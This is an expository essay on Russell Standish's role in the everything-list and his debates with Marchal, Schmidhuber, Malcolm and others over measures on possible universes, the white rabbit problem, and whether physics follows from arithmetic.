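# Russell Standish on the everything-list: his debates with Bruno Marchal, Jürgen Schmidhuber and others

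## The everything-list and Standish's part in it

The everything-list is an email discussion group about the idea that all possible universes exist. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and programmer, founded it in January 1998, and it was still active in January 2026. Russell Standish, an Australian computational scientist, is a long-standing contributor who argued there for a theory of his own. His book *Theory of Nothing* (2006) records much of what the members discussed. He later helped translate into English a book by Bruno Marchal, a correspondent with whom he argued about whether physics could follow from arithmetic.

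The list began as an offshoot of the Extropians list, a forum for futurists. On 15 January 1998 people there were sharing a paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Replying to Hal Finney, Dai (1998), in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, observed that Schmidhuber's ideas resembled and complemented those of the physicist Max Tegmark, although neither author referred to the other. Less than four hours later Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE*, invited the same readers to a new list and suggested some questions for it. Dai asked what the set of all possible universes is, what would be a reasonable probability distribution for the universe one is in, and why the future seems more random than the past. Dai also asked whether one should expect, before looking at a universe, that it has many observers, and how to predict the future and "postdict" the past. Dai proposed reading the papers by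 Schmidhuber and Tegmark and one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the doomsday argument, which uses a person's place in the order of human births to estimate how many humans will ever live.

Two of the disputes Standish later joined, over how to weigh universes against one another and over what an observer should expect to experience next, grew out of these questions. Marchal brought to the list the claim that physics follows from arithmetic, which did not grow out of them.

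Dai, who hosted the list, started twelve threads between 19 January and 9 June 1998, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, with titles such as "lost in the many worlds" and "momentary and persistent minds". The last of Dai's threads it records, from March 2010, introduced members to LessWrong, a discussion site Dai had turned to by then. Outside the list, Dai is better known for Crypto++, a library of cryptographic software, and for b-money, a 1998 proposal for electronic cash that the bitcoin white paper cites.

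Finney, a programmer, shared that background. Both had belonged to the cypherpunks, a group that wanted to protect privacy through cryptography. When Tim (2002), another cypherpunk, joined the everything-list in July 2002, Dai remarked that two of the most prominent cypherpunks were now on it and wondered what that meant. Schmidhuber, of the Swiss research institute IDSIA, used the list to try out work in progress. In *on formally describable universes and measures*, Schmidhuber (2000) announced a long paper there and asked for corrections and simpler proofs. Marchal had defended a thesis in France in 1998 on what follows if people are digital machines. In *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal (2023) traces this question back to the age of eight and a fear of death. Alastair Malcolm, like Standish, worked on why our universe is orderly if disorderly ones also exist. Jacques Mallah disagreed with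 Standish about which moment of experience an observer should expect.

The list was first hosted by the internet provider Eskimo North, and Dai (2002), in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, was still directing readers there in June 2002. By January 2008 members were writing through Google Groups. The list's page there, *everything list*, has threads from the second week of January 2026, including sixteen messages on Bell experiments and non-locality in quantum mechanics, some by Alan Grayson and Brent Meeker.

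The messages vary a good deal in quality, so anyone reading the archive for its arguments has to do some sifting. New members introduce themselves with a "joining" post. Argand (2008), a lecturer at a school in England with a research degree in cosmology, posted *joining* on New Year's Day, and Standish sent a welcome the same day. Within a week or so the thread had turned to Standish's book and then to nothingness. Hal Ruhl argued that a "Nothing" must become a "Something" because it cannot answer a question about its own duration, and Gevin Giorbran offered a private arithmetic in which zero contains all the other numbers. Günther Greindl, a philosopher of science at the University of Vienna, replied that the word "nothing", used this way, refers to no object, much as a null pointer in a computer program points nowhere.

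### The ideas behind the debates

An ensemble theory holds that a whole collection of universes exists, all equally real. Its appeal is simplicity. A few words specify the set of all whole numbers, whereas specifying one particular thousand-digit number usually takes about a thousand digits. Likewise, it may be simpler to suppose that all possible universes exist than to suppose only this one, with its particular particles and constants. The drawback is that such a theory seems to rule nothing out. Standish took the title of *Theory of Nothing* from the idea that the more a theory includes, the less it predicts without extra assumptions, so the ultimate theory of everything would be a theory of nothing.

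Two decades on, members were still asking what "everything" covers. In *A universe where everything exists?*, Mindey I. (2020) asked whether such a universe would be larger than the set of all possible universes. Meeker answered that this depends on what "possible" means. No universe can both contain unicorns and lack them, but a consistent universe may well break the physical laws of this one. Marchal objected that "everything" is too ambiguous until someone states which things the theory assumes, and added that in classical set theory the collection of all sets is not itself a set. Tomas Pales gave the usual reason, that any set has more subsets than members, so no set can be the biggest.

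Tegmark's ensemble consists of all mathematical structures. A structure is, roughly, a set of elements and the relations among them. The whole numbers with addition are one example, and a curved four-dimensional space-time whose fields obey certain equations is another. Tegmark proposes that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Some structures have parts complex enough to be aware of themselves, such as human beings. Tegmark calls these parts self-aware substructures.

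The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, describes a smaller ensemble than Tegmark's. When a photon meets a half-silvered mirror, quantum mechanics describes it with a wave function in which it both passes through and bounces off. On the textbook account, a measurement leaves just one of these outcomes. In Everett's account the wave function never collapses in this way, so both outcomes occur, and the observer divides into one who sees the photon pass and one who sees it bounce. All the branches obey the same laws, though Tegmark's structures need not. The branches can have different weights. If the mirror lets through nine photons in ten, there are still two outcomes, but the one in which the photon passes carries nine-tenths of the weight.

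Schmidhuber and Marchal start from computer programs. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, in which a head moves along an endless tape one square at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other once that machine's table is on its tape. Its programs are finite strings of symbols, so one can number them all.

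Running them one after another would not work. Some programs never stop, and Turing proved that no general method can pick these out in advance, so the machine might stay with program 1 for ever. The universal dovetailer is a program that gets round the difficulty by taking turns. In each round it gives one more step to every program it has already started, and then starts one new program. For the first three programs the opening looks like this:

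| Round | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 | | |
| 2 | step 2 | step 1 | |
| 3 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 |

Round 4 adds program 4, and so on without end. Program *k* takes its *n*th step in round *n* + *k* − 1, so every step of every program runs after a finite wait. For instance, the hundredth step of program 3 falls in round 102 and is the 5,154th step overall. The dovetailer is short and simple, yet it carries out every computation. If some computation amounts to a universe or a mind, the dovetailer will run that one too.

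Computationalism, which Marchal also calls Mechanism, is the hypothesis that a mind could be a computation. Marchal explains that people can survive with an artificial heart or kidney, and that under this hypothesis they could also survive with an artificial brain, so long as it copied the original at a sufficiently fine level. Marchal's thesis takes this as a premise, without defending it, and concludes that physics would reduce to the psychology of machines. In Marchal's view, a reader who dislikes the conclusion should either reject an assumption or find a mistake. Computationalism is a claim about minds and does not state that the physical universe is the output of a program, a possibility Schmidhuber explored.

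Each of these theories then needs weights. With ten universes one could count how many are orderly, but in an infinite collection the share can depend on how the universes are listed. The share of whole numbers that are even, for example, settles at a half in the usual order, but at a third if the same numbers are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers for each even one. A measure avoids this problem by giving weights to sets directly, as probability does. For infinite strings of 0s and 1s, the simplest measure treats each digit as the toss of a fair coin. The strings that begin with 1 then have a weight of 1/2, those that begin with 101 have a weight of 1/8, and in general those that share a particular opening of *n* digits have a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

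Other measures are possible, and the statement that all the strings exist does not by itself select one. Dai was already asking for a measure when he asked about a reasonable distribution over universes. In his 2000 paper, Schmidhuber restricted the allowed measures by assuming that the history of our universe comes from a formally describable probability distribution.

One can also attach weights to experiences. In June 2002, Finney put a puzzle to Dai about observer moments, each of which is a single moment of one observer's experience. Suppose you can either run a very pleasant experience twice, identically, or run it once and a slightly less pleasant experience once. The first option has the higher average, but the second contains two different experiences. The better choice depends on whether an exact copy of a moment adds anything to the world, and therefore on whether copies add measure.

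The concept of an observer moment has critics on the list. In the 2020 thread Telmo Menezes suggested thinking of a universe as the set of all its inhabitants' moments of experience. Meeker doubted that experience comes in moments, since experiences last for a time and overlap. Meeker pointed out that as you back away from a television, the speaker's lips and voice seem simultaneous until, at some distance, the sound suddenly lags. Up to that point the brain has been synchronising them. Menezes agreed that a definition might be impossible. An observer moment is probably best treated as an idealisation, like the point masses of mechanics, and any problem with it also affects arguments that assign a weight to each observer moment.

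### Standish as theorist, recorder and translator

Standish set out his own theory in the paper *Why Occam's Razor* and again in the book *Theory of Nothing*. The theory's ensemble consists of all infinite strings of 0s and 1s, of which any observer reads only a finite part. *Theory of Nothing* adds to the assumption that everything exists a requirement that the reality we observe be compatible with our existence within it. Standish expects the theory's predictions to come from this requirement, because it ties the laws of physics to facts about observers.

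Standish also meant the book to help newcomers to the list. Discussion there was technical and often referred back to earlier discussion, so newcomers needed some kind of summary, but nobody seemed to have time to write a list of frequently asked questions. Standish tried to supply one as part of the book and to relate the subject to the wider philosophical literature. This is very useful for a debate that took place in thousands of emails, but the book is a participant's account. Where Standish describes a quarrel in which he took a side, the messages are better evidence of what his opponents thought.

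Standish signed his January 2008 reply to Argand as an associate professor of mathematics at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. The book had been out for more than a year by then. In what must be a later message, he signs as visiting professor of mathematics at the same university and principal of a firm called High Performance Coders. That message is fairly typical of the list's tone. In it he raises the possibility that matter does not curve space-time but is more like a topological defect, a flaw in the structure of space-time that no smoothing can remove. He admits to having "no idea if this idea has legs" and to lacking the mathematics to work it through.

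In the same signature, Standish calls *The Amoeba's Secret* his "latest project". He and Kim Jones translated the book, in which Marchal tells how the thesis came about, from childhood questions about death to the argument itself. A copy dated 12 August 2023 has a licence that lets anyone redistribute and adapt the text. English readers can therefore check Standish's objections to Marchal against Marchal's own account.

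## How to weigh possible universes: Standish, Malcolm and Schmidhuber

If all possible universes exist, many of them have matched ours exactly until now but are about to depart from the patterns we have observed. In one, a white rabbit will fly past the window in a minute. There seem to be many more ways for a universe to break these patterns than to keep them, so it is not obvious why anyone should expect ours to carry on as before. For this reason, the philosopher John Leslie dismissed the idea that all logically possible universes exist. Members of the everything-list call this the white rabbit problem, an expression they took from Marchal, who had *Alice in Wonderland* in mind.

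A measure could solve this problem by giving orderly universes more total weight than the others, even if there are fewer of them. It is hard to find a measure that does this without simply assuming that orderly universes weigh more.

### Schmidhuber's Great Programmer

In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), Schmidhuber imagined a "Great Programmer" who runs all possible universes on one big computer by dovetailing. A universe counts as possible if its history moves in discrete steps and each state takes finitely many bits to describe. Running all of them takes less information than running one, because a program for a single universe usually has to include all the chance events in its history.

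Most histories are irregular. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Schmidhuber therefore weighted each history by the probability that a computer fed random symbols as its program would produce it, rather than weighting all histories equally. This weighting is called the universal prior, and short programs dominate it. In binary, a history with a 100-bit program is about 2⁵⁰ times as probable as one that needs 150 bits. A universe that follows regular laws until a certain day and then fills with rabbits needs extra instructions, so it has less weight.

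Members of the list raised two difficulties with this in 1999. One was that the dovetailer is a short program that produces every universe, including those with white rabbits, so all universes would seem to have equally short descriptions. Schmidhuber answered that the information in a universe is the length of the shortest program that computes only that universe. The digits of pi may well contain our history, but specifying where would take many more bits.

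The other difficulty was the choice of computer, since someone could build a universal machine on which a flying-rabbit universe has a tiny program. Schmidhuber agreed, but replied that such a machine would need millions of internal states instead of about ten, and that almost all other universes would still need programs of nearly the same length as before. His reply is right about universes in general, but the white rabbit problem compares particular universes, and the theorem he relied on allows the exceptions to be the ones with rabbits. The argument therefore also needs a preference for simple machines, which is a reasonable but further assumption.

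### The speed prior

The universal prior ignores running time, so a short program gets the same weight however long it takes to produce its output. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the long paper announced on the list in December 2000, Schmidhuber proposed an alternative called the speed prior. He reasoned that whoever computed our universe presumably had limited resources, so universes that are quick to compute should get more weight.

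The paper starts from a version of the dovetailer that divides computing time among programs as efficiently as possible. It works in phases, each about twice as long as the one before, and gives shorter programs more steps. Each universe then appears as quickly as if its fastest program ran alone, apart from a constant factor. Schmidhuber postulated that the universes this method cannot compute within time *t* should have a combined probability of 1/*t*.

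If Schmidhuber is right, the probability that our universe will last 1,024 times as long as it has so far is at most 1/1,024. More surprisingly, nothing in it is really random. The timing of beta decay looks random, but a short, fast program would compute it, and the decays would follow a pattern that physicists have not yet noticed. The pattern might connect events far apart in space.

Finding such a pattern would be strong evidence for the theory, but failing to find one would be weak evidence against it, because no general method finds the shortest program for given data. Cryptographers also use short, fast pseudorandom generators whose output nobody can in practice distinguish from random data.

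Dai read the paper and noticed that the speed prior gives random strings far lower probabilities than the other priors do. A random string of *n* bits has no description much shorter than itself, so its probability under the other priors is about 2⁻ⁿ. Under the speed prior it is about 2⁻²ⁿ. The string's program has about *n* bits, which contributes one factor of 2⁻ⁿ, and the program does not run its first step until about phase *n*, which contributes another. For 20 random bits, the probability falls from about one in a million to about one in a trillion. Dai could see why one might favour strings that are fast to compute, but not why random strings should become so much rarer.

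Schmidhuber replied that even the paper's most generous priors give truly random universes a vanishing probability, and that the speed prior adds only the assumption that the pseudorandom generator is fast. Infinite random strings would take uncountable resources to compute, so they make no sense computationally.

Dai answered the same day that this did not address the objection. Each random universe is improbable, but there are very many of them. The 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits have a total probability of about 1 if each has probability 2⁻ⁿ, but only 2⁻ⁿ if each has probability 2⁻²ⁿ. Dai compared two programs that contain the laws of our universe. One reads the rest of its input as random events, while the other uses the rest as a pseudorandom generator to compute the events. The first is probably a little shorter, and it gets more weight under every prior in the paper except the speed prior.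 If the second gets more weight, one could in theory compute the entire history of the universe from a single tea leaf.

Dai's arithmetic seems right. Any particular endless sequence of coin tosses has a probability of zero, but a coin tossed for ever still produces one of them. Schmidhuber can appeal to the paper's opening assumption that a finite program describes our universe's history, but this excludes true randomness. The prediction about beta decay then depends either on that assumption or on penalizing each random bit twice.

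### Standish's equal weights

Standish had by then proposed a measure that needs no programmer. He took up Dai's question about how to weight different universes in a message of 14 July 1999, *White Rabbits, Measure and Max* (Standish, 1999). He assumed that every description is an infinite string, but that only its first *n* bits carry information and the rest are "don't care" values. If all the infinite strings have equal weight, a world fixed by *n* bits has weight 2⁻ⁿ. Simpler worlds therefore have more weight, without any added preference for simplicity. Standish called this the "minimum information principle". He expected it to lead to simple physical laws and a relatively long evolution before conscious beings appear.

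Standish developed the idea in *Why Occam's Razor*, a paper that went online in 2000 and came out in a journal in 2004. He argued that Tegmark's ensemble fits inside Schmidhuber's, at least if one keeps to mathematics that follows from axioms by mechanical rules, because a program can list the theorems. Schmidhuber's ensemble is in turn a mathematical structure, so it is a member of Tegmark's. Standish kept the strings but dropped the machine, because the complete set of strings can be specified without specifying any bits and so contains zero information, whereas he estimated that the dovetailer contains a few hundred bits.

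The observer takes over the machine's job. Standish treats an observer, O, as a rule that reads a string from the beginning and, after finitely many bits, attaches a meaning to it. Several openings, or prefixes, can have the same meaning. The weight of a meaning *s* is

P_O(s) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over every prefix *p* that O reads as *s*, and |*p*| is the number of bits O reads. The complexity of the meaning is C = −log₂ P_O(s), measured in bits.

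| Prefixes that O reads as one meaning | Weight | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| one, of 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| one, of 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 20 bits |
| two, of 10 bits each | 1/512 | 9 bits |
| 1,024, of 20 bits each | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |

A long prefix weighs very little, but if the observer treats a thousand prefixes of the same length alike, together they weigh about as much as a single prefix ten bits shorter. If O is a universal computer, the formula gives Schmidhuber's universal prior, with two symbols instead of the three used in the 1997 paper. The mathematics is then the same, and the disagreement is about what reads the prefixes.

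### Measure and probability

Schmidhuber did not accept the equal weights, and by October 2001 the argument had become bad-tempered. Standish accused Schmidhuber of "an enormous confusion between measure and probability distribution". Schmidhuber told him to read any introduction to measure theory and referred him to a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. On 29 October Standish thanked Schmidhuber for the excellent reference, which constructs the measure that, according to Standish, Schmidhuber had said did not exist.

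To define a probability measure on infinite strings, one only has to give their finite prefixes weights that meet two conditions, which Sterkenburg states in a thesis. The empty prefix must have a weight of 1, and the weights of *x*0 and *x*1 must add up to the weight of *x*. Standish's equal weights amount to the fair-coin measure, which satisfies both. Each single infinite string then has a weight of zero. This causes no contradiction, because weights only have to add up over collections that can be listed, and the infinite strings can't all be listed.

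The programs can be put in an infinite list, though, and they can't all have the same probability. If each had a probability of one in a million, the first two million would already total 2, but probabilities must total 1. Any other positive probability would also give a total above 1, and zero would give a total of zero. Giving each program a weight of 1 does define a measure, but its total is infinite, so it is not a probability.

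Schmidhuber was therefore right that measures in general are not probability distributions. An objection to equal weights would be sound if it concerned a list of programs, but it does not apply to Standish's infinite strings, where the uniform measure exists and has a total of 1. Standish had also wrongly claimed that programs that halt have measure zero. He corrected this in the same message. He had been thinking of a result about compressible strings.

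That result matters more than the quarrel. There are only as many computable infinite strings as there are programs, so the strings are countable and together have measure zero under the uniform measure. Schmidhuber's universes, as complete histories, therefore have measure zero in Standish's ensemble, where nearly every description eventually turns into noise.

Schmidhuber also asked what the zero information was relative to, since the usual definitions need a method of description such as a Turing machine. Standish replied that it was zero relative to the observer, or to anything else. Any procedure that sorts descriptions into groups of equivalent descriptions would do, including a neural network. This works for the whole set because its weight is 1 under any such procedure, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The information in any smaller set depends on the procedure.

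### What happens to the rabbits

Malcolm replied to the original message of July 1999 on the same day and was not convinced. A universe with a flying rabbit has a longer description than ours and so weighs less, but there may be a great many universes of that kind. Suppose ours takes 100 bits to describe and a typical universe of that kind takes 120. Each of those weighs about a millionth as much as ours, so a million of them would together weigh about the same. Malcolm thought visible oddities might be few enough, since people can only perceive so many in a lifetime. But rabbits could also be under the floorboards or in the Andromeda galaxy. Universes with those have even longer descriptions, but there might be so many of them that they dominate.

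Standish answered the next morning by comparing our universe to a program that never reads beyond its *n*th bit, and a contrived universe to the same program with a bug that makes it go on to read the "don't care" bits. Someone inside the contrived universe would usually notice nothing wrong, because random bits look like noise. A rabbit, however, requires a very particular pattern. Standish guessed that specifying one would take about as many bits as Avogadro's number, roughly 10²³, so the chance of seeing it would be 1 in 2 to the power of 10²³.

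*Why Occam's Razor* makes this into a general claim about observers. People have evolved to recognise patterns quickly and to tolerate errors, for instance to tell a lion from a lion-shaped rock in time to run. They process finitely many bits of a description and ignore the rest. Each short description therefore has many longer, random ones that the observer cannot tell from it, and their weights add up, as in the last row of the table. Artificial neural networks also tolerate errors, but most computer programs do not, since changing one bit can change everything they do.

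This also deals with the rabbits in Andromeda. If nobody can tell a universe that contains them from one that does not, the universes with rabbits add to the weight of the world we see instead of competing with it.

Standish credits the solution to his emails with Malcolm that July. Malcolm had sent Leslie his own version, which counts axioms instead of bits (Malcolm 2000, *WR/Induction failure problem*). Suppose our universe needs *m* axioms, and a universe whose laws will suddenly change needs *m* + *p*. Among all combinations of axioms up to some larger number, more contain the first universe, because it leaves *p* more places free for unrelated axioms. If there were ten choices for each place and *p* were 3, the first universe would appear a thousand times as often.

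But that compares our universe with only one of the many ways it could go wrong. Malcolm's count works only if most of the extra axioms are about something else, just as Standish's works only if observers ignore most of the extra bits.

Standish's number is probably too large. He assumes that one has to specify the rabbit molecule by molecule, on the grounds that no physical process produced it. But a universe that already contains rabbits could have a rule for copying one of them to a new place, which would take far fewer than 10²³ bits. Every extra bit still halves the weight, so flying rabbits may remain rare, but Standish has not shown that they are as rare as he says.

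### How much the observer has to explain

If all strings have equal weight, the next bit is as likely to be 0 as 1, even after an observer has read a thousand bits and found an orderly world in them. In Schmidhuber's theory, the random bits go into a computer, and a short program that has produced a regular history will probably go on producing one. Standish's strings have no such tendency, so the observer's way of reading has to supply all the regularity.

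Standish says that way of reading comes from evolution. But natural selection can favour animals that are good at spotting lions only if lions keep looking and behaving much as they did before, so a world in which brains evolve is already orderly. If the argument is meant to explain why there is any order at all, the appeal to evolution is circular.

Standish's replies on the list suggest a more modest aim. Jesse Mazer (2001), in *Global measure and "one structure, one vote"*, asked members what justified their weights. A theory of everything is attractive because it removes the question "why these laws?", but it may only replace that question with "why this measure?". Standish answered that he did not need a measure over everything, because he was asking which universe you will most probably see, given the observer you are. His rule was "one description, one vote", and unequal weights came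 from the observer treating different descriptions as the same.

That avoids the circle but leaves the observers unexplained. Mazer had already said that an observer-relative measure would not explain why you are one type of observer rather than another. Standish also admitted that some ways of grouping descriptions would produce measures as odd as one that puts all the weight on a single string. An observer who grouped them that way would presumably live in a very strange world. Standish cannot say such observers are rare, because he has no weights for kinds of observer. He thought the question of the most likely form of consciousness might never have an answer.

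In the thread *White Rabbit vs. Tegmark*, one member suspected more broadly that one can get any answer by picking the right measure, and that people in an obviously complicated universe would be writing papers about why complexity is natural. The respondent conceded that this was a potential problem and needed more work.

The later paper *Law without law* (*Quantum*, 2020) also starts from observers, but it uses algorithmic information theory instead of equal weights to assign probabilities to an observer's next state. This favours simple continuations from the start, a preference for simplicity that Standish had hoped to do without. An objective world then emerges in the long run as a statistical regularity.

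### The Occam catastrophe

If simpler worlds have more weight, the simplest should have the most, and we should expect to observe a blank world. Standish calls this problem the Occam catastrophe in *Theory of Nothing*. He answers that observers must be self-aware. An observer must therefore find itself in the world it observes, and that world must be complex enough to contain it. An observer should still expect the simplest of such worlds.

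Only the length of the description counts, so our universe's enormous size is not an objection. Simple laws and a big bang may take fewer bits than one brain listed atom by atom. The requirement itself is the weaker point. *Why Occam's Razor* concedes that it is not trivial, since we might be living in a virtual reality whose laws need not be compatible with our existence. Self-awareness also does not obviously require seeing a body that obeys the laws of physics, since someone can be self-aware in a dream.

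The requirement matters more because of the way Standish treats randomness. For a Turing machine, two random strings are as different as any strings can be, and each has maximum complexity, but a human finds both meaningless, so they count as the same. In the 2001 thread Standish concluded that random strings have almost no complexity for us. He later called this his main departure from Schmidhuber and from Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist whose 2010 theory of everything counts the bits needed to locate the observer within it. Standish thought Hutter was wrong to treat all random bits as significant.

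The formula gives the same result. Nearly all of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits are patternless. An observer who reads them all as "noise" gives that meaning a weight close to 1 and a complexity close to zero. This lets Standish treat the random tails of his descriptions as noise in an orderly world, but it also makes plain noise the most probable thing to see. Only the requirement that observers find themselves in what they see rules this out.

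## Whether physics follows from arithmetic: Standish and Marchal

Standish says little in his theory about what an observer is. Marchal assumes that observers are computations and argues that physics must then follow from arithmetic. *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)* (Marchal 2000) sets out this argument in 15 steps, which Marchal had sent to Standish and the list a few weeks earlier. *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (Marchal 2004) reduces them to eight.

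The argument has three premises. The first is computationalism, which Marchal nicknames "yes, doctor" after a patient who accepts a digital copy of their brain. The copy might have to reproduce neurons, molecules or something finer, and "brain" covers whatever the patient's consciousness needs, even if that is the whole Milky Way. Nobody can know which level of detail is right, so anyone who says yes makes a leap of faith.

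The second premise is the Church-Turing thesis, which implies that any universal computer can imitate any other exactly, apart from speed. The third is arithmetical realism, the view that statements such as "1 + 1 = 2" or "this program will stop" are true or false regardless of what people think or whether a physical universe exists. Marchal distinguishes this from the much stronger claim that only numbers exist, which he does not assume.

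### Copying a person

If a digital copy preserves you, you can travel as data. Suppose a machine in Brussels scans and destroys your body, and machines in Washington and Moscow each build a copy of you, along with the diary you were carrying. One copy writes "Washington" in the diary and the other writes "Moscow", but neither records seeing both cities. Someone watching from outside can predict everything that happens, but in Brussels you cannot predict which city you will see. Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy.

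Suppose every copy returns to Brussels and repeats the trip until each has made it ten times. This produces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 diaries. Only one lists Washington ten times, while 252 list each city five times and 912 (89 per cent) list Washington between three and seven times. Most of the diarists will think they have been tossing a fair coin, although the machines followed a fixed rule.

John Clark, who argued with Marchal on the list for years, rejects this step. After the copying, two people have an equal claim to the word "you", so Clark thinks "where will you end up?" is a badly formed question. Marchal replies that the question is about what you will write in your diary, and each diary will contain a definite answer.

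Clark is right that the traveller isn't missing any fact about what will happen. Standish (2016) agrees in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* that the question is ill-posed, and says this is why even an omniscient god could not answer it. But the traveller still has to decide what to expect before entering the machine. The diaries are a reason to expect either city equally, though not proof, because counting them this way means assuming that every diary has the same weight.

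### From copying to physics

Marchal next varies the trip in ways the traveller cannot detect. If Moscow stores the data for a year before building its copy, neither copy can feel the delay, so the odds should stay the same. If the machine in Brussels leaves the original alive and Amsterdam builds a copy, the original is like a copy made without delay, so the traveller should give even odds to ending up in Brussels or Amsterdam. The odds should also stay the same if Moscow is a good enough computer simulation.

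Now suppose the universe is robust, which for Marchal means that it can run the universal dovetailer forever. You are about to drop a pen. The dovetailer will reach your present mental state infinitely often and continue from it in every way a program can. Delays and hardware make no difference to your expectations, so all these continuations count as your possible futures. You can expect the pen to fall only if it falls in most of them, by some suitable measure. The laws of physics are then regularities among the continuations of observers.

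Nobody inside the dovetailer's computations could tell whether it runs on silicon, cogs or pebbles moved by a child. Standish calls this barrier a "Turing curtain".

The white rabbit problem arises again here, since in some continuations the pen turns into a rabbit. Marchal saw that choosing a measure was difficult. He imagined ten simulated destinations, one of Washington and nine of an identical Moscow. If experiences that nobody can tell apart count only once, the probability of Moscow is 1/2 instead of 9/10. But if one then gives each distinct next state of a brain the same weight, a brain with *n* binary inputs has 2ⁿ equally likely continuations, and every experiment should look like white noise.

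Marchal therefore weighted whole histories instead of single states, starting from the person's present state, as Standish also does. He considered using Schmidhuber's universal prior for this but could not specify how. He had told Standish that the prior would be enough only if your brain were the entire multiverse, a remark Standish did not understand. The difficulty is that infinitely many programs pass through the same state of an ordinary brain, so no single program's history is yours. If Marchal's argument is sound, it shows where the laws of physics come from, but it does not show what they are, and Marchal admits that it provides no way to calculate the probabilities.

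### A universe too small for the dovetailer

Someone who accepts all this can still reply that our universe will never run enough of the dovetailer to matter. Present computers could run only a short initial part of it, and the universe may end before any conscious program starts. In that case, only ordinary brains would count.

Standish associates this reply with ultrafinitism, the view that there is a largest number. A finite universe limits the numbers anyone will ever compute, but an arithmetical realist can accept that and still believe in larger ones. Ultrafinitists reject those larger numbers, and with them the endless computations that Marchal finds in arithmetic. Their objection is to his third premise, whereas the small universe is an objection to the assumption that something physical runs the dovetailer.

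Clark holds that physical hardware is essential. In July 2019 he wrote that nobody had ever calculated 2 + 2 without matter. Marchal (2019) answered that a computer in Turing's sense is a mathematical object, which a number can encode, and asked how matter could interfere with the computations in arithmetic. Although arithmetical realism implies that a given program reaches a given state at its millionth step, it is not obvious that anyone feels anything as a result.

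Marchal's eighth step is meant to close this gap. In it, he argues against physical supervenience, the thesis that what someone experiences at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time. In 1988 he published an argument against combining this thesis with computationalism, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin independently published another in 1989.

### The film and the lazy machine

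Marchal's version is the Movie Graph Argument. It starts with an artificial brain made of parts on a glass plate that signal to one another with light. A camera films the brain while it dreams. An engineer then cuts the connections and projects the film onto the plate, so that every part still lights up at the right moment. If physical activity is all that matters, the dream continues. The plate no longer has any effect, so the engineer can remove it and then switch off the lamp. That leaves a film moving through a projector. But motion is relative, so someone running past a stationary film would do just as well. Whether there is a dream would then depend on whether anyone is running, which Marchal finds absurd.

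Maudlin (1989) asked in *Computation and Consciousness* how little a machine could do while running a program that produces, say, a toothache. He started with an ordinary Turing machine, Klara, which stores each bit in a water trough that is either full or empty. He then arranged the troughs in the order Klara visits them during the toothache. Where Klara would return to a trough, he put a second one in the row and joined the two with a pipe. Scurfield (2005), in *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, gave the list an example where the machine visits locations 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3. The row then has six troughs, and pipes join the second to the fourth and the third to the fifth.

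A mechanical arm can now pass along the row, filling and emptying the right troughs without reading them. It would make the same movements whatever they contained, so it is not running Klara's program. Maudlin therefore added a frozen copy of Klara at each trough, and a float to release it if the water level was not as expected. The whole assembly, which he called Olympia, would respond correctly to any contents, so it does run the program. But during the toothache only the arm does any work, and every copy of Klara stays still.

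Next, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each Klara, without touching the gears. The Klaras would now jam if a float released them, so Olympia no longer runs the program. A computationalist has to say that the toothache has gone, even though the machine's motion has not changed.

Maudlin concluded that running a particular program cannot be enough for consciousness, whereas Marchal kept computationalism and gave up materialism. Marchal (2015) wrote that both arguments prove computationalism and materialism incompatible, but that he and Maudlin leaned opposite ways about which to abandon. Maudlin's Olympia argument does not by itself settle which of them is right.

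Maudlin allowed that a silicon brain might be conscious, since its parts could affect one another much as neurons do. Someone who agrees with him could say yes to the doctor and still doubt that every machine running the same program would have the same experience. David Nyman suggested on the list that consciousness might belong to specific physical activities, just as a simulated car cannot take anyone to the real shops. Marchal (2006), in *computationalism and supervenience*, replied that either a computer can imitate those activities, which changes nothing, or it cannot, and computationalism is false. But Nyman's point was that imitating the activities might not be enough to produce consciousness. Marchal's premise rules out that possibility, so accepting the premise requires more than trust in one well-made artificial brain.

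Other critics doubted that Olympia does so little. In 2009 Mazer pointed out that when the arm fills one trough, water also runs through the pipes into another that the arm will reach later, so different programs may still leave different patterns of cause and effect. Marchal (2009) answered that the causal structure has no physical role and recommended the film version instead. This answer does not meet the objection, because water flows through the pipes during the run. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) objects that in a real computation the input must actively cause what the machine does, and that in Olympia it does not.

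In *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), the philosopher Colin Klein classed Olympia with Turing's O-machines, which can consult an "oracle" for answers they do not work out themselves. Olympia's oracle is the prepared sequence of movements. On Klein's view Olympia still computes, but its basic operations differ from Klara's, so claims about Olympia do not count against theories that tie the mind to the architecture of a Turing machine. This defends computationalism by making it stricter, since a machine must go through the right operations as well as respond correctly to every input. Klein's argument also weakens Marchal's eighth step. Standish calls the objection interesting but does not answer it.

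### Standish between Maudlin and Marchal

In *Theory of Nothing*, Standish called computationalism strictly false but a useful approximation. He thought brains need randomness, which a program following fixed rules cannot supply. He granted that Marchal's version allows for subjective randomness, as in the diaries of the people who made ten trips. He also took Olympia to show that counterfactual worlds, in which events went differently, are real. If the frozen Klaras make a difference to the toothache, they must be running somewhere. But this follows only if one keeps both computationalism and physical supervenience, and Maudlin gives up computationalism.

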